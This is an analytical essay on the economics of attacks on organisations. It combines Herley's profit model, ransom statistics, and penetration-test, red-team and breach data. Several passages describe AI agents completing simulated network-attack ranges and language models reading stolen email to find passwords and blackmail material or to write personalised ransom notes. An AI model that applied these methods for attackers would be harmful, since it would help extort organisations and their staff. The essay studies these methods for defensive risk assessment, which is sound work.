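Most organisations get through a year without a serious breach. Good defences would explain that, but so would a shortage of attackers who expect to make money. Florêncio and Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, developed the second explanation around 2010 after asking why people who ignored most security advice usually came to no harm. Their 2011 paper, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, cited a survey in which 20 percent of users had a pet's name or a significant date as a password. But according to estimates at the time, fewer than 5 percent of users had an account hijacked in a year.

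The paper is about consumers and deliberately excludes businesses. Extended to organisations, the argument is that most of them are weak too, but attackers left them alone because breaking in took skilled labour that cost more than the average victim would yield. Some parts of this reasoning hold up better than others when applied to organisations.

### Why the average matters

An attacker who wants to get into one particular account looks for its weakest point. Most internet criminals instead pick one method and try it on as many people as possible, so a person's weakest point matters only if that method exploits it.

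Florêncio and Herley illustrate this with a bank account that holds $100 and has the name of the owner's dog as its password. Suppose 1 percent of customers choose such a password, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1 percent of customers and the bank username for 1 percent. Multiplying these rates gives one usable account per million customers. If 100 criminals try the same trick on the same million people, they all get into the same account and have to share the $100, so each earns $1 on average.

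The general condition has the same form. Suppose an attacker tries one method on *N* targets, at a total cost of *C*. Target *i* gives way with probability *p*ᵢ and is then worth *G*ᵢ to the attacker, unless a bank or somebody else blocks the theft, which happens with probability *s*. The attack pays when

(1 − *s*) × (*p*₁*G*₁ + *p*₂*G*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*G*ₙ) > *C*

Dividing both sides by the number of targets means that the average takings per target, including targets that yield nothing, must exceed the average cost per target. For a single attempt that nobody blocks, success rate × gain must exceed cost.

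Attackers rarely know each target's *p* and *G* in advance, so they usually cannot attack only the profitable ones. Suppose that 10 firms in 1,000 would each yield $200,000 and the other 990 nothing, and that an attempt on any firm costs $4,800 and succeeds 20 percent of the time. An attempt on one of the ten brings in $40,000 on average, but an attempt on a firm picked at random brings in only $400. An attacker who cannot tell the firms apart therefore loses an average of $4,400 per attempt and eventually stops attacking all of them, including the ten lucrative ones, however weak they are.

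Other people's precautions therefore protect the careless. If enough people guard against a method, it becomes unprofitable and attackers drop it, even though it would still work on the few who did nothing. Even a large number of careless people can be protected, provided they are careless in different ways.

This last point is less reassuring for organisations, because thousands of them run the same firewall or file-transfer product and so share any flaw in it. In the summer of 2025 the ransomware group Akira used a single vulnerability to attack mid-sized companies in record numbers, according to Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025). Coveware, which helps victims deal with extortionists, described the approach as cheap for the attackers and said that demands were lower than usual but a higher share of victims paid.

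### Telling rich victims from poor ones

Some attacks take almost the same time and money however many people they reach. Sending ten million phishing emails takes hardly more of either than sending five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report of a talk by Herley. Other attacks take separate effort for each victim. The $2,800 it costs to send 350 million spam emails would pay for attacking only 386 people by hand, according to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010).

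An attacker who works by hand has to earn far more from each victim to make up for this. That is possible only if a few victims are worth much more than the rest and the attacker can identify them. Wealth is concentrated enough to meet the first condition, since fewer than 2 percent of Americans have above-average wealth, according to figures in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. But that concentration also means a targeted attacker should ignore nearly everyone.

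It is hard for attackers to recognise which targets are worth attacking. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, treated this as a problem of diagnosis. If a fraction *d* of targets is worth attacking, and an attacker needs a fraction *T* of attempts to pay off, the attacker must find a visible feature that is about *T*/*d* times as common among worthwhile targets as among the others. If 1 target in 10,000 is worth attacking and 1 attempt in 20 must pay off, the feature must be 500 times as common. Mammography has been refined for decades, and a positive result is still only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it.

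The problem is much easier when attempts are cheap. If only 1 attempt in 1,000 has to pay off, the required ratio in the same population falls from 500 to 10, which a signal weaker than a mammogram could provide.

Criminals could probably always pick out profitable targets more easily among organisations than among consumers. A company's industry, headcount and often its turnover are public, so a criminal can estimate what it could afford. Outsiders can less easily tell whether the company has working backups, how weak its network is, or whether its directors would pay.

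### What access costs and what ransoms earn

Initial access brokers are criminals who break into organisations and sell the access to others. Herley cites old prices of $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in developed countries, or less than 20 cents each, but these were mostly home computers. In the early 2020s, brokers on criminal forums commonly asked between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars for access to a company's network.

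Ransom figures are newer, though each source covers a different set of victims. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025* and Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) give Coveware's numbers for two quarters. Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026) gives figures from GuidePoint Security, which also negotiates for victims. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) is a security company's survey of organisations hit by ransomware.

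| Source | Period | Share of victims who paid | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware, in SecurityWeek | July–September 2025 | 23% | about $377,000 | $140,000 |
| Coveware | April–June 2026 | Record low; 15% where attackers only stole data | $1,880,612 | $150,000 |
| GuidePoint, in Hinton | July–September 2026 | Just under 21% of 29 cases, down from 50% a year earlier | $321,000 | Not given |
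| Sophos | 2026 survey | 48% of those whose data attackers encrypted | Not given | $769,000 |

Sophos' higher share conflicts less with the other figures than it seems to, because it counts only victims who had lost the use of their data. They have a stronger reason to pay than companies whose files were only copied. GuidePoint warns that its cases lean towards the severe ones, and six paying clients are too few to establish a trend. No source here is a random sample of victims, but both negotiating firms found that a large majority now refuse to pay.

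In spring 2026 the average extortion payment in Coveware's data was more than twelve times the median. A handful of very large payments caused the gap, many of them from law firms whose confidential records the Silent Ransom group had stolen. A criminal who extorts hundreds of victims can count on earning roughly the average per payment, but one who extorts five will probably earn much less and may not receive a large payment.

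These sums make access look cheap. If every purchase from a broker led to a ransom demand, and 23 percent of victims paid $377,000 on average, access to a company would be worth about $87,000. Brokers asked for a small fraction of that, even when victims paid more often. Either access was plentiful or most of the work and risk came after the purchase. Both would suggest that getting in was not what limited criminals.

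### What each attempt has to earn

If one attempt in five succeeds, each success has to bring in more than the cost of five attempts. For a penetration tester who works 80 hours at $60 an hour, an attempt costs $4,800, so each success has to bring in more than $24,000. The threshold falls to $7,200 for an AI agent that takes the same 80 hours at $18 an hour, and to about £325 for automated attempts that cost about £65 each. The hourly rates come from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), and the £65 comes from British government tests summarised in *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*.

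These thresholds are averages over all successful breaches, including those where the victim refuses to pay. If 23 percent of victims pay, the average payment has to be over four times the threshold.

| Attacker | Cost of one attempt | Average gain needed per successful breach | Average ransom needed if 23% pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester, 80 hours at $60 | $4,800 | $24,000 | about $104,000 |
| AI agent, 80 hours at $18 | $1,440 | $7,200 | about $31,000 |
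| One automated attempt | about £65 | £325 | about £1,400 |

On Coveware's figures for mid-2025, even the human attacker makes money. An attempt is worth 20 percent of 23 percent of $377,000, or about $17,300, and costs $4,800. Extorting organisations that can pay such sums was profitable without AI, and criminals have done it for years. The claim that attacking did not pay is therefore too strong for these organisations, and any protection they had must have come from something else, such as a shortage of skilled criminals.

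With the same success and payment rates, an attempt on a firm that could pay at most $10,000 is worth only about $460. Both the tester and the $18-an-hour agent would lose money on it, but an attempt costing £65 would make a good profit. The third view is therefore most convincing for small organisations, which are also the ones that cheap automation would expose most.

The earlier example of the 1,000 firms also changes. At about $80 per attempt, attacking all of them would cost $80,000 and bring in $400,000 on average, so the attacker would no longer need to know which ten were worth attacking.

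The 20 percent figure is an assumption. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the best run in the tests behind the £65 figure completed 22 of 32 steps, so no run achieved a full takeover. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview later completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, put the earlier model's best run at about $80 and noted that Mythos cost five times as much per token, the unit of text by which AI companies charge. A Mythos run of the same length would cost around $400, and with 3 in 10 runs succeeding, each takeover would cost around $1,300. That is still very cheap, but nobody was defending the simulated network.

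The price of human labour is also uncertain. The $60 is based on the average salary of an American penetration tester, and a criminal in a poorer country might work for $15 an hour. At that rate, the 80 hours would require a gain of only $6,000, less than with the $18 agent. The agent's advantage would then be that an attacker can start a thousand more the same afternoon.

The example also leaves out most of what happens after the break-in. Someone has to find the valuable files, contact the victim, negotiate, and turn the payment into money the criminals can spend without being identified. Partners in the operation usually want a share. Dividing by the success rate covers the computing cost of ordinary failures, but an attacker whose run fails can also lose a server or a working stolen password, or have an account closed by an AI company. Each additional victim also gives the police another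 chance to identify the attacker, and an hourly rate does not account for the risk of prison.

If turning each successful breach into money costs *M*, the required gain rises from *C*/*p* to *C*/*p* + *M*. With *M* at $5,000, the human attacker needs $29,000 per success, and an attacker making $80 attempts needs $5,400. The second figure is nearly one-fifth of the first, up from one-sixtieth when *M* is left out. Making break-ins cheaper can't bring the required gain below *M*.

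### Turning access into money

Herley thought most of the difficulty lay in getting the money out. Stealing bank passwords was easy, but banks could reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves needed people who would accept the money and send it on by an irreversible route. Each of these "money mules" could make only one or two transfers. The need to recruit mules therefore limited how much thieves could steal, and stolen passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the balances they gave access to.

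Ransomware solved much of that problem for attackers who target organisations. A manufacturer's production schedules may be worthless to a thief, but the manufacturer will pay to get them back, and it can pay in cryptocurrency, which no bank can recall. This is one of the main reasons the argument based on consumers doesn't fully apply to companies.

Victims have since become harder to extort. The ransomware gang CL0P specialises in buying a zero-day for a widely used product, stealing data from as many of the product's users as possible and extorting each one. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of the victims paid in the first such campaign, in 2021. That campaign affected more than 100 organisations and probably earned the gang tens of millions of dollars from an exploit that reportedly cost a few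 hundred thousand. CL0P had run four more such campaigns by the end of 2025. By spring 2026, only 15 percent of Coveware's clients paid when the attackers had only stolen data.

Coveware thinks victims have learned that paying for silence often fails. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found it had kept data it had promised to delete. Breaking in faster doesn't make paying for silence more reliable, and may make it less so if more criminals end up holding copies of the same data.

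The gang that did earn large sums in 2026 relied on people rather than automation. Silent Ransom's members telephoned law firm staff while posing as the IT department, and some walked into offices and persuaded staff to let them use a computer. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) forecast that this kind of campaign would affect most of the 100 largest American law firms. Its open letter to senior partners noted that firms' websites list the partners' names, practices and direct telephone numbers. Such partners are the victims a targeted attacker should look for, because their value is concentrated and easy to see. Reports from October 2026 that ransomware gangs were overloaded also suggest that criminals were not short of access.

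Yet AI may also make it cheaper to turn access into money. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that criminals have so far had to choose between attacking many victims in the same crude way and studying a few closely. Ransomware encrypts everything because it would be too expensive to have people read a million victims' files and work out what each would pay most to keep private, but a language model can read them.

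The researchers tested this on half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70 percent of the items it flagged were passwords. A language model found over 600, with more than 95 percent correct. Without human help, a model also found evidence that an executive was having an affair with a colleague, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Reading the emails with a language model cost about $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. The researchers said in May 2025 that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but prices for a given level of ability have been falling, so cost is probably less of an obstacle now.

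Occasional mistakes matter little here, because a criminal whose model misjudges one victim in ten loses roughly a tenth of the takings. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) also concludes that automation makes smaller victims worth extorting, because the work no longer needs a skilled team. Its prototype used about $0.70 of computing per run and wrote a personalised ransom note for each victim.

But reading files and writing notes are only part of *M*. A model that accurately describes a company's secrets may still fail to convince its directors that paying will keep them secret. It can help plan how to launder a payment, but the money eventually has to reach a person. Persuading victims and collecting the money may become the new bottleneck, leaving criminals with access to far more organisations than they can profitably extort.

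Competition could also reduce profits. If several gangs use the same cheap agents, they will often break into the same weak firms, and a firm that has just paid one ransom has less left for the next. Florêncio and Herley predicted this for any easy attack, because the most vulnerable victims attract the most thieves. Lower profits per gang would do little to help victims, though, because extra attempts make a breach more likely.

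An attack can also cost the victim far more than it earns the attacker. Sophos put the average cost of recovering from a ransomware incident at $1.7 million, up 11 percent in a year. If an attempt costs £65, a criminal has little reason to stop just because most victims refuse to pay, and those victims still have to rebuild their systems.

The profit condition never applied to attackers who want something other than money. Florêncio and Herley excluded spies, vandals and people with a grudge from their model. A state that wants to disrupt hospitals doesn't need its attacks to make a profit, and cheaper attempts let it do more damage on the same budget.

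### Whether attackers are moving to smaller victims

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses the same profit condition and predicts that AI will raise attackers' success rates and lower their costs faster than defences can improve. GuidePoint now says that risk models built on attackers' effort need revisiting. If high costs were protecting small organisations, criminals should be starting to target them as costs fall.

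The number of known victims has risen. The security company Check Point counted a record 2,830 ransomware victims in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). GuidePoint counted 2,760, also a record. The ten largest gangs accounted for less than half of the activity (Davison, 2026, *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*). Easier entry into the business would produce more small gangs, but police action against large gangs can have the same effect.

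Such counts come largely from the websites where gangs name their victims, and gangs mostly name those who refuse to pay, so the lists grow when fewer victims pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same. If the share who paid fell from 50 to 21 percent everywhere, as it did among GuidePoint's clients, that alone would raise the number of refusals by 58 percent. Even 2,830 victims a quarter, or about 11,000 a year, is a tiny share of the world's businesses.

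Coveware's clients have become larger. The median victim had 750 employees in spring 2026, up 50 percent from the previous quarter. Companies with more than 10,000 employees made up 19.2 percent of cases, also an increase, and firms with 11 to 100 employees made up 18.2 percent. This is some evidence against a rush towards small victims, but Coveware's cases would largely miss such a rush if it involved very small firms, because a business with eight employees is unlikely to hire a specialist negotiator. Insurance claims from those firms would be better evidence.

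## What penetration tests and red-team exercises show

Penetration test results can give a success rate per attempt because, unlike counts of ransomware victims, they include the attacks that failed. Security companies and government agencies have published results from several hundred tests, but the share in which outsiders reached the internal network ranges from 21 to 96 percent.

### Two companies with very different results

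The highest figures come from a Russian security company, Positive Technologies. Its *Cybercriminals Can Penetrate 93% of Local Company Networks* reports that an outsider could get into the internal network in 93 percent of the tests the company ran between mid-2020 and mid-2021, in two days on average. MSSP Alert's *Hackers Penetrate 93% of Local Company Networks, Cyber Simulation Finds* puts the number of tests at 45. The testers attacked real systems belonging to clients who had agreed to publication, and stopped one step before doing harm. Most clients were banks and other financial firms, energy companies, government bodies, manufacturers or IT companies. Both headlines apply the 93 percent figure to company networks in general, although it comes from a few dozen customers.

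The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the company in April 2021, accusing it of supporting Russian intelligence. The sanctions have little to do with how well its testers work, but they are a reason to want the result confirmed by other sources.

Positive Technologies' *Pentesting results for 2023* covers 28 projects at large Russian companies. Testers who started outside reached the internal network in 96 percent of tests, on the first day at the earliest and after ten days on average. In every test that began inside, they gained the highest privileges, which amounts to full takeover. This took six and a half hours in one test and one to seven days in the others.

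The published percentages are consistent with 27 tests from outside, one of which failed, and 16 from inside. These samples are small, so the success rates are uncertain. A 95 percent confidence interval for the outside tests runs from about 81 percent to nearly 100, and the rate for the inside tests could be as low as 79 percent.

| Tests | Internal network reached from outside | Average time | Within reach of a low-skilled attacker |
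|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Technologies, 2019 | 93% | 4 days | – |
| Positive Technologies, mid-2020 to mid-2021 | 93% | 2 days | – |
| Positive Technologies, 2022 | 96% | about 5 days | 84% |
| Positive Technologies, 2023 | 96% | 10 days | 63% |

Testers' success rate hardly changed, but their work seems to have become harder. They took five times as long in 2023 as in 2020–21, and between 2022 and 2023 the share of clients within reach of a low-skilled attacker fell by a quarter. Differences between each year's clients could explain some of this. A success rate close to 100 percent is also a poor measure of progress, since defences can improve a good deal before testers start to fail.

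Rapid7's *Under the Hoodie 2019* (2019) reported a very different result. Testers who started from outside reached the internal network only 21 percent of the time, and tests of web applications led to a site-wide compromise in fewer than 3 percent of cases. If 21 percent were the right figure for a serious attempt, it would be false that most organisations can be breached, at least among clients like Rapid7's.

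The time available to testers doesn't explain the difference. Rapid7 assumed an average of about eight to ten days per test in the next edition of its report, which drew on 206 tests from June 2019 to June 2020. Positive Technologies needed only four days on average in 2019. Difficulty getting updates after many Western suppliers left Russia in 2022 can't explain the difference either, because the rate was already 93 percent in 2019.

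A better explanation is that the testers were allowed to attack different things. Positive Technologies' 2023 results include only projects in which clients imposed no significant restrictions. Many Rapid7 clients probably asked for narrower tests. Over 70 percent of the web applications Rapid7 tested ran outside the client's own data centre, so a tester could take over such an application completely and still be no closer to the office network.

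Criminals don't accept restrictions on what they may attack, so 21 percent is probably too low for judging this claim. Commercial interest could have inflated the Russian figure, since the company sells these tests and recommends its own vulnerability software in the 2023 results. But Rapid7 also sells tests, and it published a number that makes its customers look fairly safe. Most likely, testers who are allowed to try anything get into well over half of the large organisations that hire them. Neither company's data supports a much more precise estimate.

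### How the testers differ from a moderately skilled attacker

The people who ran the Russian tests were more skilled than the attacker in the claim. In the 2023 external tests, they found 16 zero-days, six of them critical. RAND's experts gave a tier 2 attacker only a 20 to 40 percent chance of succeeding with zero-days.

Positive Technologies judged that an outside attacker with low skills could have broken into 63 percent of the clients it tested. It defines a simple attack as one that needs only basic knowledge, published exploits and automated tools, so much of it needs little human involvement. Outdated software left critical flaws in 70 percent of the external tests. Testers guessed or cracked passwords in 72 percent of projects, including dictionary words and the company's own name followed by a year.

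The 63 percent figure is based on experts' opinions about which of the routes they had found looked easy. A route usually looks easier once somebody has found it, and nobody tested beginners on the same target. A beginner with the right tools might have tried many useless things first, or given up.

An ordinary commercial penetration test costs roughly as much as the attack in the claim. Ten working days cost $4,800 at the rate used earlier, which is within RAND's tier 2 budget. Government red teams, which may spend months on one target, are closer to tier 3 or above.

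Permission also makes a tester's work easier. Testers don't have to hide from the police or risk prison over a careless login, and they can call the client when a system behaves oddly. But permission also comes with limits that criminals don't have. Testers must avoid breaking anything the business depends on and stop on an agreed date, and they usually need further consent to attack a supplier or an employee's home computer. It is hard to say whether permission helps testers more than it limits them. For organisations whose main weakness is a supplier, tests probably understate the danger.

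### What government testers found

CISA's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* (2024) draws on 143 assessments that the agency and the US Coast Guard carried out in the year to September 2023 on federal agencies, critical infrastructure operators, and some state, local and tribal bodies. The assessors' most successful attacks used common methods such as phishing, default passwords and valid accounts (logins that the organisation's systems accept as genuine). They used valid accounts in 41 percent of successful attempts.

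CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) calls the percentage for each technique its success rate, but the percentages for gaining entry add up to 100, so they are shares of the successes. Valid accounts could make up 41 percent of successful entries whether the testers got into nearly every organisation or only a few, and the results sheet doesn't give the overall rate of entry. Cybersecurity Dive reported that attackers had used valid accounts in two in five successful intrusions into critical infrastructure, but the intruders were testers from CISA and the Coast Guard.

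One of the agency's figures does count organisations. CISA reports that in 89 percent of the Coast Guard's assessments, testers cracked captured password data and gained access to domain administrator accounts, which control an entire Windows network. This is close to the Russian result for tests that began inside the network, and these testers had no product to sell.

U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command's annual *Cyber Trends and Insights in the Marine Environment* also describes 24 assessments in 2024 of ports, shipping companies and other maritime organisations that had asked for help. Testers got in with phished passwords 45 percent of the time, down from 66 percent the year before, although the report's scorecard gives 53 percent for phishing. They found default passwords in use at 71 percent of organisations, down from 94 percent. About 37 percent had multi-factor login, which requires a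 second proof of identity besides the password, and the testers got around it in roughly half of those. Using consumer hardware, they also cracked 46 percent of the 17,000 scrambled passwords they had captured within four days, down from 60 percent the year before.

The newest figure, for 2025, is that a simple phishing attack worked 53 percent of the time, according to *High-tech boardings and old-school threats* (Murray, 2026). The earlier improvement either stopped or reversed, depending on which of the two figures for 2024 is right. The numbers are small. *U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Report* (Sivesind, 2026) gives a total of 42 operations for 2025, the same as in 2024, when only 24 of the 42 were assessments.

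These rates cover only phishing. Coast Guard testers also look for leaked passwords and unpatched internet-facing systems, so the share of organisations they could enter by any route is at least as high as the share they entered by phishing, and probably a good deal higher. This puts the share at about half or more among organisations that volunteered for a test.

In seven of the 2025 missions, the Coast Guard's teams attacked networks defended by AI software. Murray reports that one properly configured product detected the simulated attack within 30 seconds, while badly configured ones detected nothing.

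### Exercises in which somebody could have stopped the attack

Red-team exercises measure whether anyone would notice an attack, which ordinary penetration tests rarely do, because the attackers try to stay hidden and most of the defenders don't know it is an exercise. CISA has published detailed accounts of three red-team exercises.

In 2022 a large infrastructure operator with a mature security programme asked CISA for a three-month exercise. CISA's team gained its first footholds through personalised phishing emails, then took over a domain controller, the server that manages accounts and permissions across a Windows network. Multi-factor login kept the team out of one especially sensitive system, and it ran out of time before it could reach another.

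Nobody had noticed the team, so it took 13 actions designed to provoke a response. The log of the exercise records that somebody isolated a machine during one of them, so CISA's summary is slightly too harsh in stating that the organisation detected nothing even then. But nobody reacted when the team sent a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network, or when it created new accounts and made them network administrators.

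CISA (2024) describes a red-team exercise against a large federal agency that was given no warning. For about five months in 2023, the team imitated a foreign state's hackers, but it got in by ordinary means, through a web server that the agency had not updated and through a phishing email. From the web server, the team could not reach the Windows part of the network because it lacked the passwords. After getting in through the phishing email, it found administrator passwords that a former employee had left on an open file share, and it took over the whole Windows network. It then crossed into the systems of an outside partner.

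The defenders noticed none of this during the covert phase, even when a fault in one of the team's tools produced eight gigabytes of continuous traffic in an afternoon. CISA had told its contacts at the agency about the vulnerable server promptly after getting in, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available update.

The exercise in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* is the most encouraging of the three for defenders. A control that the red team had not known about blocked its phishing. The team then found a back door on a web server, probably left over from someone else's security testing, and got in through it. About two weeks later, it had taken over a domain controller.

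By then CISA had officially told the organisation how the red team had got in, and staff had begun looking for intruders. Over several weeks they cut off much of the team's access, until it held only four machines. Both sides then agreed that the defenders should stand down so that the exercise could continue. If they hadn't, they might have removed the team completely, though they might never have started looking without CISA's notification. The team never found a way into the network that held industrial equipment. According to CISA, it is not unusual for its red teams to gain control of the system that manages a network's accounts, but they rarely find defenders who can secure and monitor that system quickly.

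These results count against the view that long chains of steps usually give an intruder away. The teams were more patient and skilled than the attacker in the claim, and they were good at hiding, but that can't explain why nobody reacted to actions the teams meant defenders to see. The three exercises may not be typical, because CISA publishes these accounts as lessons, and an exercise in which defenders caught the team on the second day would be a less useful lesson.

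Testers' tactics have also succeeded against large banks, which ought to be much harder to breach. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* reviews 13 tests that British regulators oversaw on the live systems of banks, insurers and other financial institutions, with attackers modelled on states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. It lists 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses are also found in much smaller networks, such as weak passwords, passwords kept in spreadsheets, badly tuned monitoring, and help desks that didn't check who was calling.

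The Bank doesn't say how many of the 13 attacks reached their goal, so we can't calculate a success rate from its review. The review also doesn't show that a moderately skilled attacker could have done the same. It does suggest that a large budget doesn't remove ordinary faults, though a bank may still be far better than other organisations at catching attackers who exploit them.

### How the answer changes with the definition

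These figures all measure different things, so comparing them directly is risky. Positive Technologies' 2023 tests allow a fairer comparison because one team applied several definitions to the same group of companies.

| What counts as success | The testers themselves | A low-skilled attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some unacceptable event was possible | 100% | – |
| Foothold, starting from outside | 96% | 63% |
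| Full takeover, starting inside | 100% | 38% to about 63% |
| Full takeover, starting from outside (calculated) | 96% | 24% to 40% |
| The same, with nobody noticing (calculated) | 30% | 7% to 12% |

The first three rows come from the company, which gives two figures for low-skilled takeovers. Testers found a simple route to full control in 38 percent of the tests that began inside, but the company judged that a low-skilled intruder could have taken full control in about 63 percent, roughly the same share as from outside.

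The fourth row multiplies the second by the third. That treats the two stages as independent, which understates the attackers' chances, because a company that is easy to enter is probably also easy to take over. If the same companies were weak at both stages, the low-skilled figure would be 38 to 63 percent instead of 24 to 40.

The last row uses the earlier detection model, again assuming that each step goes unnoticed 90 percent of the time. Routes to full control took about 11 steps, including the steps to get in, so the whole chain goes unnoticed 31 percent of the time.

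An estimate of 90 percent for the chance that each step goes unnoticed may be too low. BetaNews' *61 percent of networks vulnerable to low-skilled hackers* reports on earlier tests in which the same company's staff started inside 23 client networks and took full control of all of them, usually within three days. Almost half of their actions were identical to the normal activity of users and administrators. If half of the 11 steps can't be told apart from ordinary work, and each of the others has a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed, the intruder completes all 11 unseen in 56 percent of cases. In CISA's exercises, two of the three takeovers went unnoticed. Three cases are weak evidence, but they fit a chance of about 96 percent per step better than 90 percent.

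So even for one set of companies, the answer could be anything from 7 to 100 percent. Someone who quotes the 96 percent as proof that an amateur could take over almost any company undetected is using a figure from the second row of the left column to support a claim that belongs in the last row of the right column.

### From clients to most organisations

A second inference, from the companies tested to organisations in general, is harder to check because no publisher of these results selected its clients at random. In 2023 the Russian company excluded clients who would not share their data or who restricted the testers. CISA's assessments cover government bodies and infrastructure, and the Coast Guard helps organisations that ask for it.

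Companies that pay for a test have a security budget and someone inside who cares enough to spend it, so they should be better defended than average. In *When Will My Entity Learn the Most from a TIBER Test?*, De Nederlandsche Bank and Deutsche Bundesbank advise institutions to have basic security in place before taking a TIBER test, the European counterpart of the British bank tests. TIBER tests are voluntary in most countries, so the worst-prepared institutions can skip them.

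Some organisations order a test because they already suspect a problem or have just been breached. Most of these samples also over-represent large or important organisations, and large companies have more ways in than small ones. The literature includes almost no firms like a six-employee accounting firm with no server, although firms of that size make up most businesses. Reaching the internal network of such a firm might give a tester access to only a printer and two laptops.

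It is reasonably safe to generalise from these tests to medium-sized and large organisations that never hire testers. If most organisations of that size could resist a serious attempt, the untested ones would have to be much stronger than the tested ones, and nobody has offered a good reason why they would be. The tests are close to worthless as evidence about very small firms, so the claim about those firms has to be supported some other way.

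Real intruders had already got into some of the companies that were tested. Positive Technologies found signs of an earlier compromise in 21 percent of its 2023 projects, including altered configuration files and tools that let an outsider run commands on a server. In 2019 it had found traces of earlier attacks at one client in six, though it also counted working passwords in public data leaks, which don't prove that anybody used them. These findings are evidence that authorised professionals weren't the only people who could get in, but they don't show how many attackers had tried and failed.

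### The company that kept the testers out

In 2023 one client stopped the testers in a buffer zone between the internet and its internal network. It had already had several penetration tests, and according to Positive Technologies it had done solid work fixing the problems those tests found. Positive Technologies gave almost the same description of the only company that kept the testers out in 2022, which may have been the same client.

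This explanation suits a business that sells penetration tests, and one or two companies are too few to establish it. Other clients may have been tested just as often and still been breached. The explanation is at least plausible, because it requires no unusual talent or money, only a willingness to fix problems that testers have already pointed out.

Only one client kept the testers out of its internal network that year, and even it was not safe from a breach in the broad sense. The company describes a client, presumably the same one, where the testers could not reach the internal network but showed that an outsider could access a database with the personal details of more than 460,000 people.

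U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command reports that in 2023 its testers warned a company operating several maritime facilities about weak passwords, missing updates, accounts with too many privileges and poor barriers inside its network. The company did not fully deal with the findings, and in 2024 criminals exploited some of the same weaknesses and spread ransomware through its systems.

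## What records of real breaches show

Records of real breaches include few failed attacks, but they cover organisations that never hired a security tester and attackers who followed no rules about what they could attack. They also show in some detail how intruders got in and how long organisations left known flaws unfixed.

### How intruders got in

The largest collection of breach records is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Verizon, an American telecoms company, combined records from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, insurers and police forces. The report covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries from November 2024 to October 2025. It counts an intrusion as a breach only if somebody unauthorised definitely obtained data, so it excludes cases where defenders removed the intruder before any theft.

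Leaving aside staff mistakes and misuse by insiders, attackers began 31 percent of these breaches by exploiting a software flaw, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Stolen credentials, previously the most common way in, fell from 22 to 13 percent. Phishing stayed at 16 percent.

The share of breaches that began with stolen credentials fell less than it appears to have, because Verizon began to count "pretexting" (deceiving someone with an invented story, often by telephone) as a separate way in. Without that change, the share would have been 16 percent. Attackers also used stolen credentials at some stage in 39 percent of breaches, more often than any other method, because a password is as useful for moving around a network as for entering it.

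Verizon also expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion and espionage campaigns. Such campaigns often exploit one flaw against hundreds of victims, so the change probably increased the share of breaches that began with a flaw. Adding 38 such breaches to a set of 100 would reduce the share that began with stolen credentials from 22 to 16 percent, even if attackers used stolen credentials as often as before.

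The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which relies on publicly known incidents up to the end of 2024, gives a different order, with stolen or misused accounts as the most common way in for the past decade, at between 43 and 60 percent of incidents. In both collections, attackers mostly get in by ordinary means, but neither is precise enough for an organisation to know which of those means to worry about most.

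If attackers can breach most organisations, they should seldom need zero-days. Verizon's chronology of 2025 cites an analysis in which attackers had used 29 percent of known exploited vulnerabilities before their public disclosure. If breaches were spread evenly over those vulnerabilities, about 9 percent of all breaches would have begun with one that attackers had used as a zero-day (29 percent of the 31 percent of breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability). The share of breaches that began with a zero-day attack could be lower, because most attackers start using a vulnerability only after its disclosure, or higher, because a single zero-day in a popular product can produce hundreds of victims. Either way, most intruders seem to have got in without a zero-day.

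Suppliers or their products were involved in 48 percent of breaches, up from 30 percent. Verizon's definition includes many cases in which an attacker exploited a flaw in software the victim had bought, so this figure overlaps heavily with the 31 percent. The definition also includes thefts of the victim's data from a supplier, where the victim's own network may have been secure.

### How long known flaws stay open

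Verizon also examined how quickly more than 13,000 organisations fixed known exploited vulnerabilities, the published flaws that CISA has confirmed attackers are using. Nearly every measure got worse in 2025.

| Known exploited vulnerabilities | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed on every affected machine | 38% | 26% |
| Not fixed on any machine | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to fix every machine | 32 days | 43 days |
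| Median number an organisation had to fix | 11 | 16 |
| Individual cases still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |

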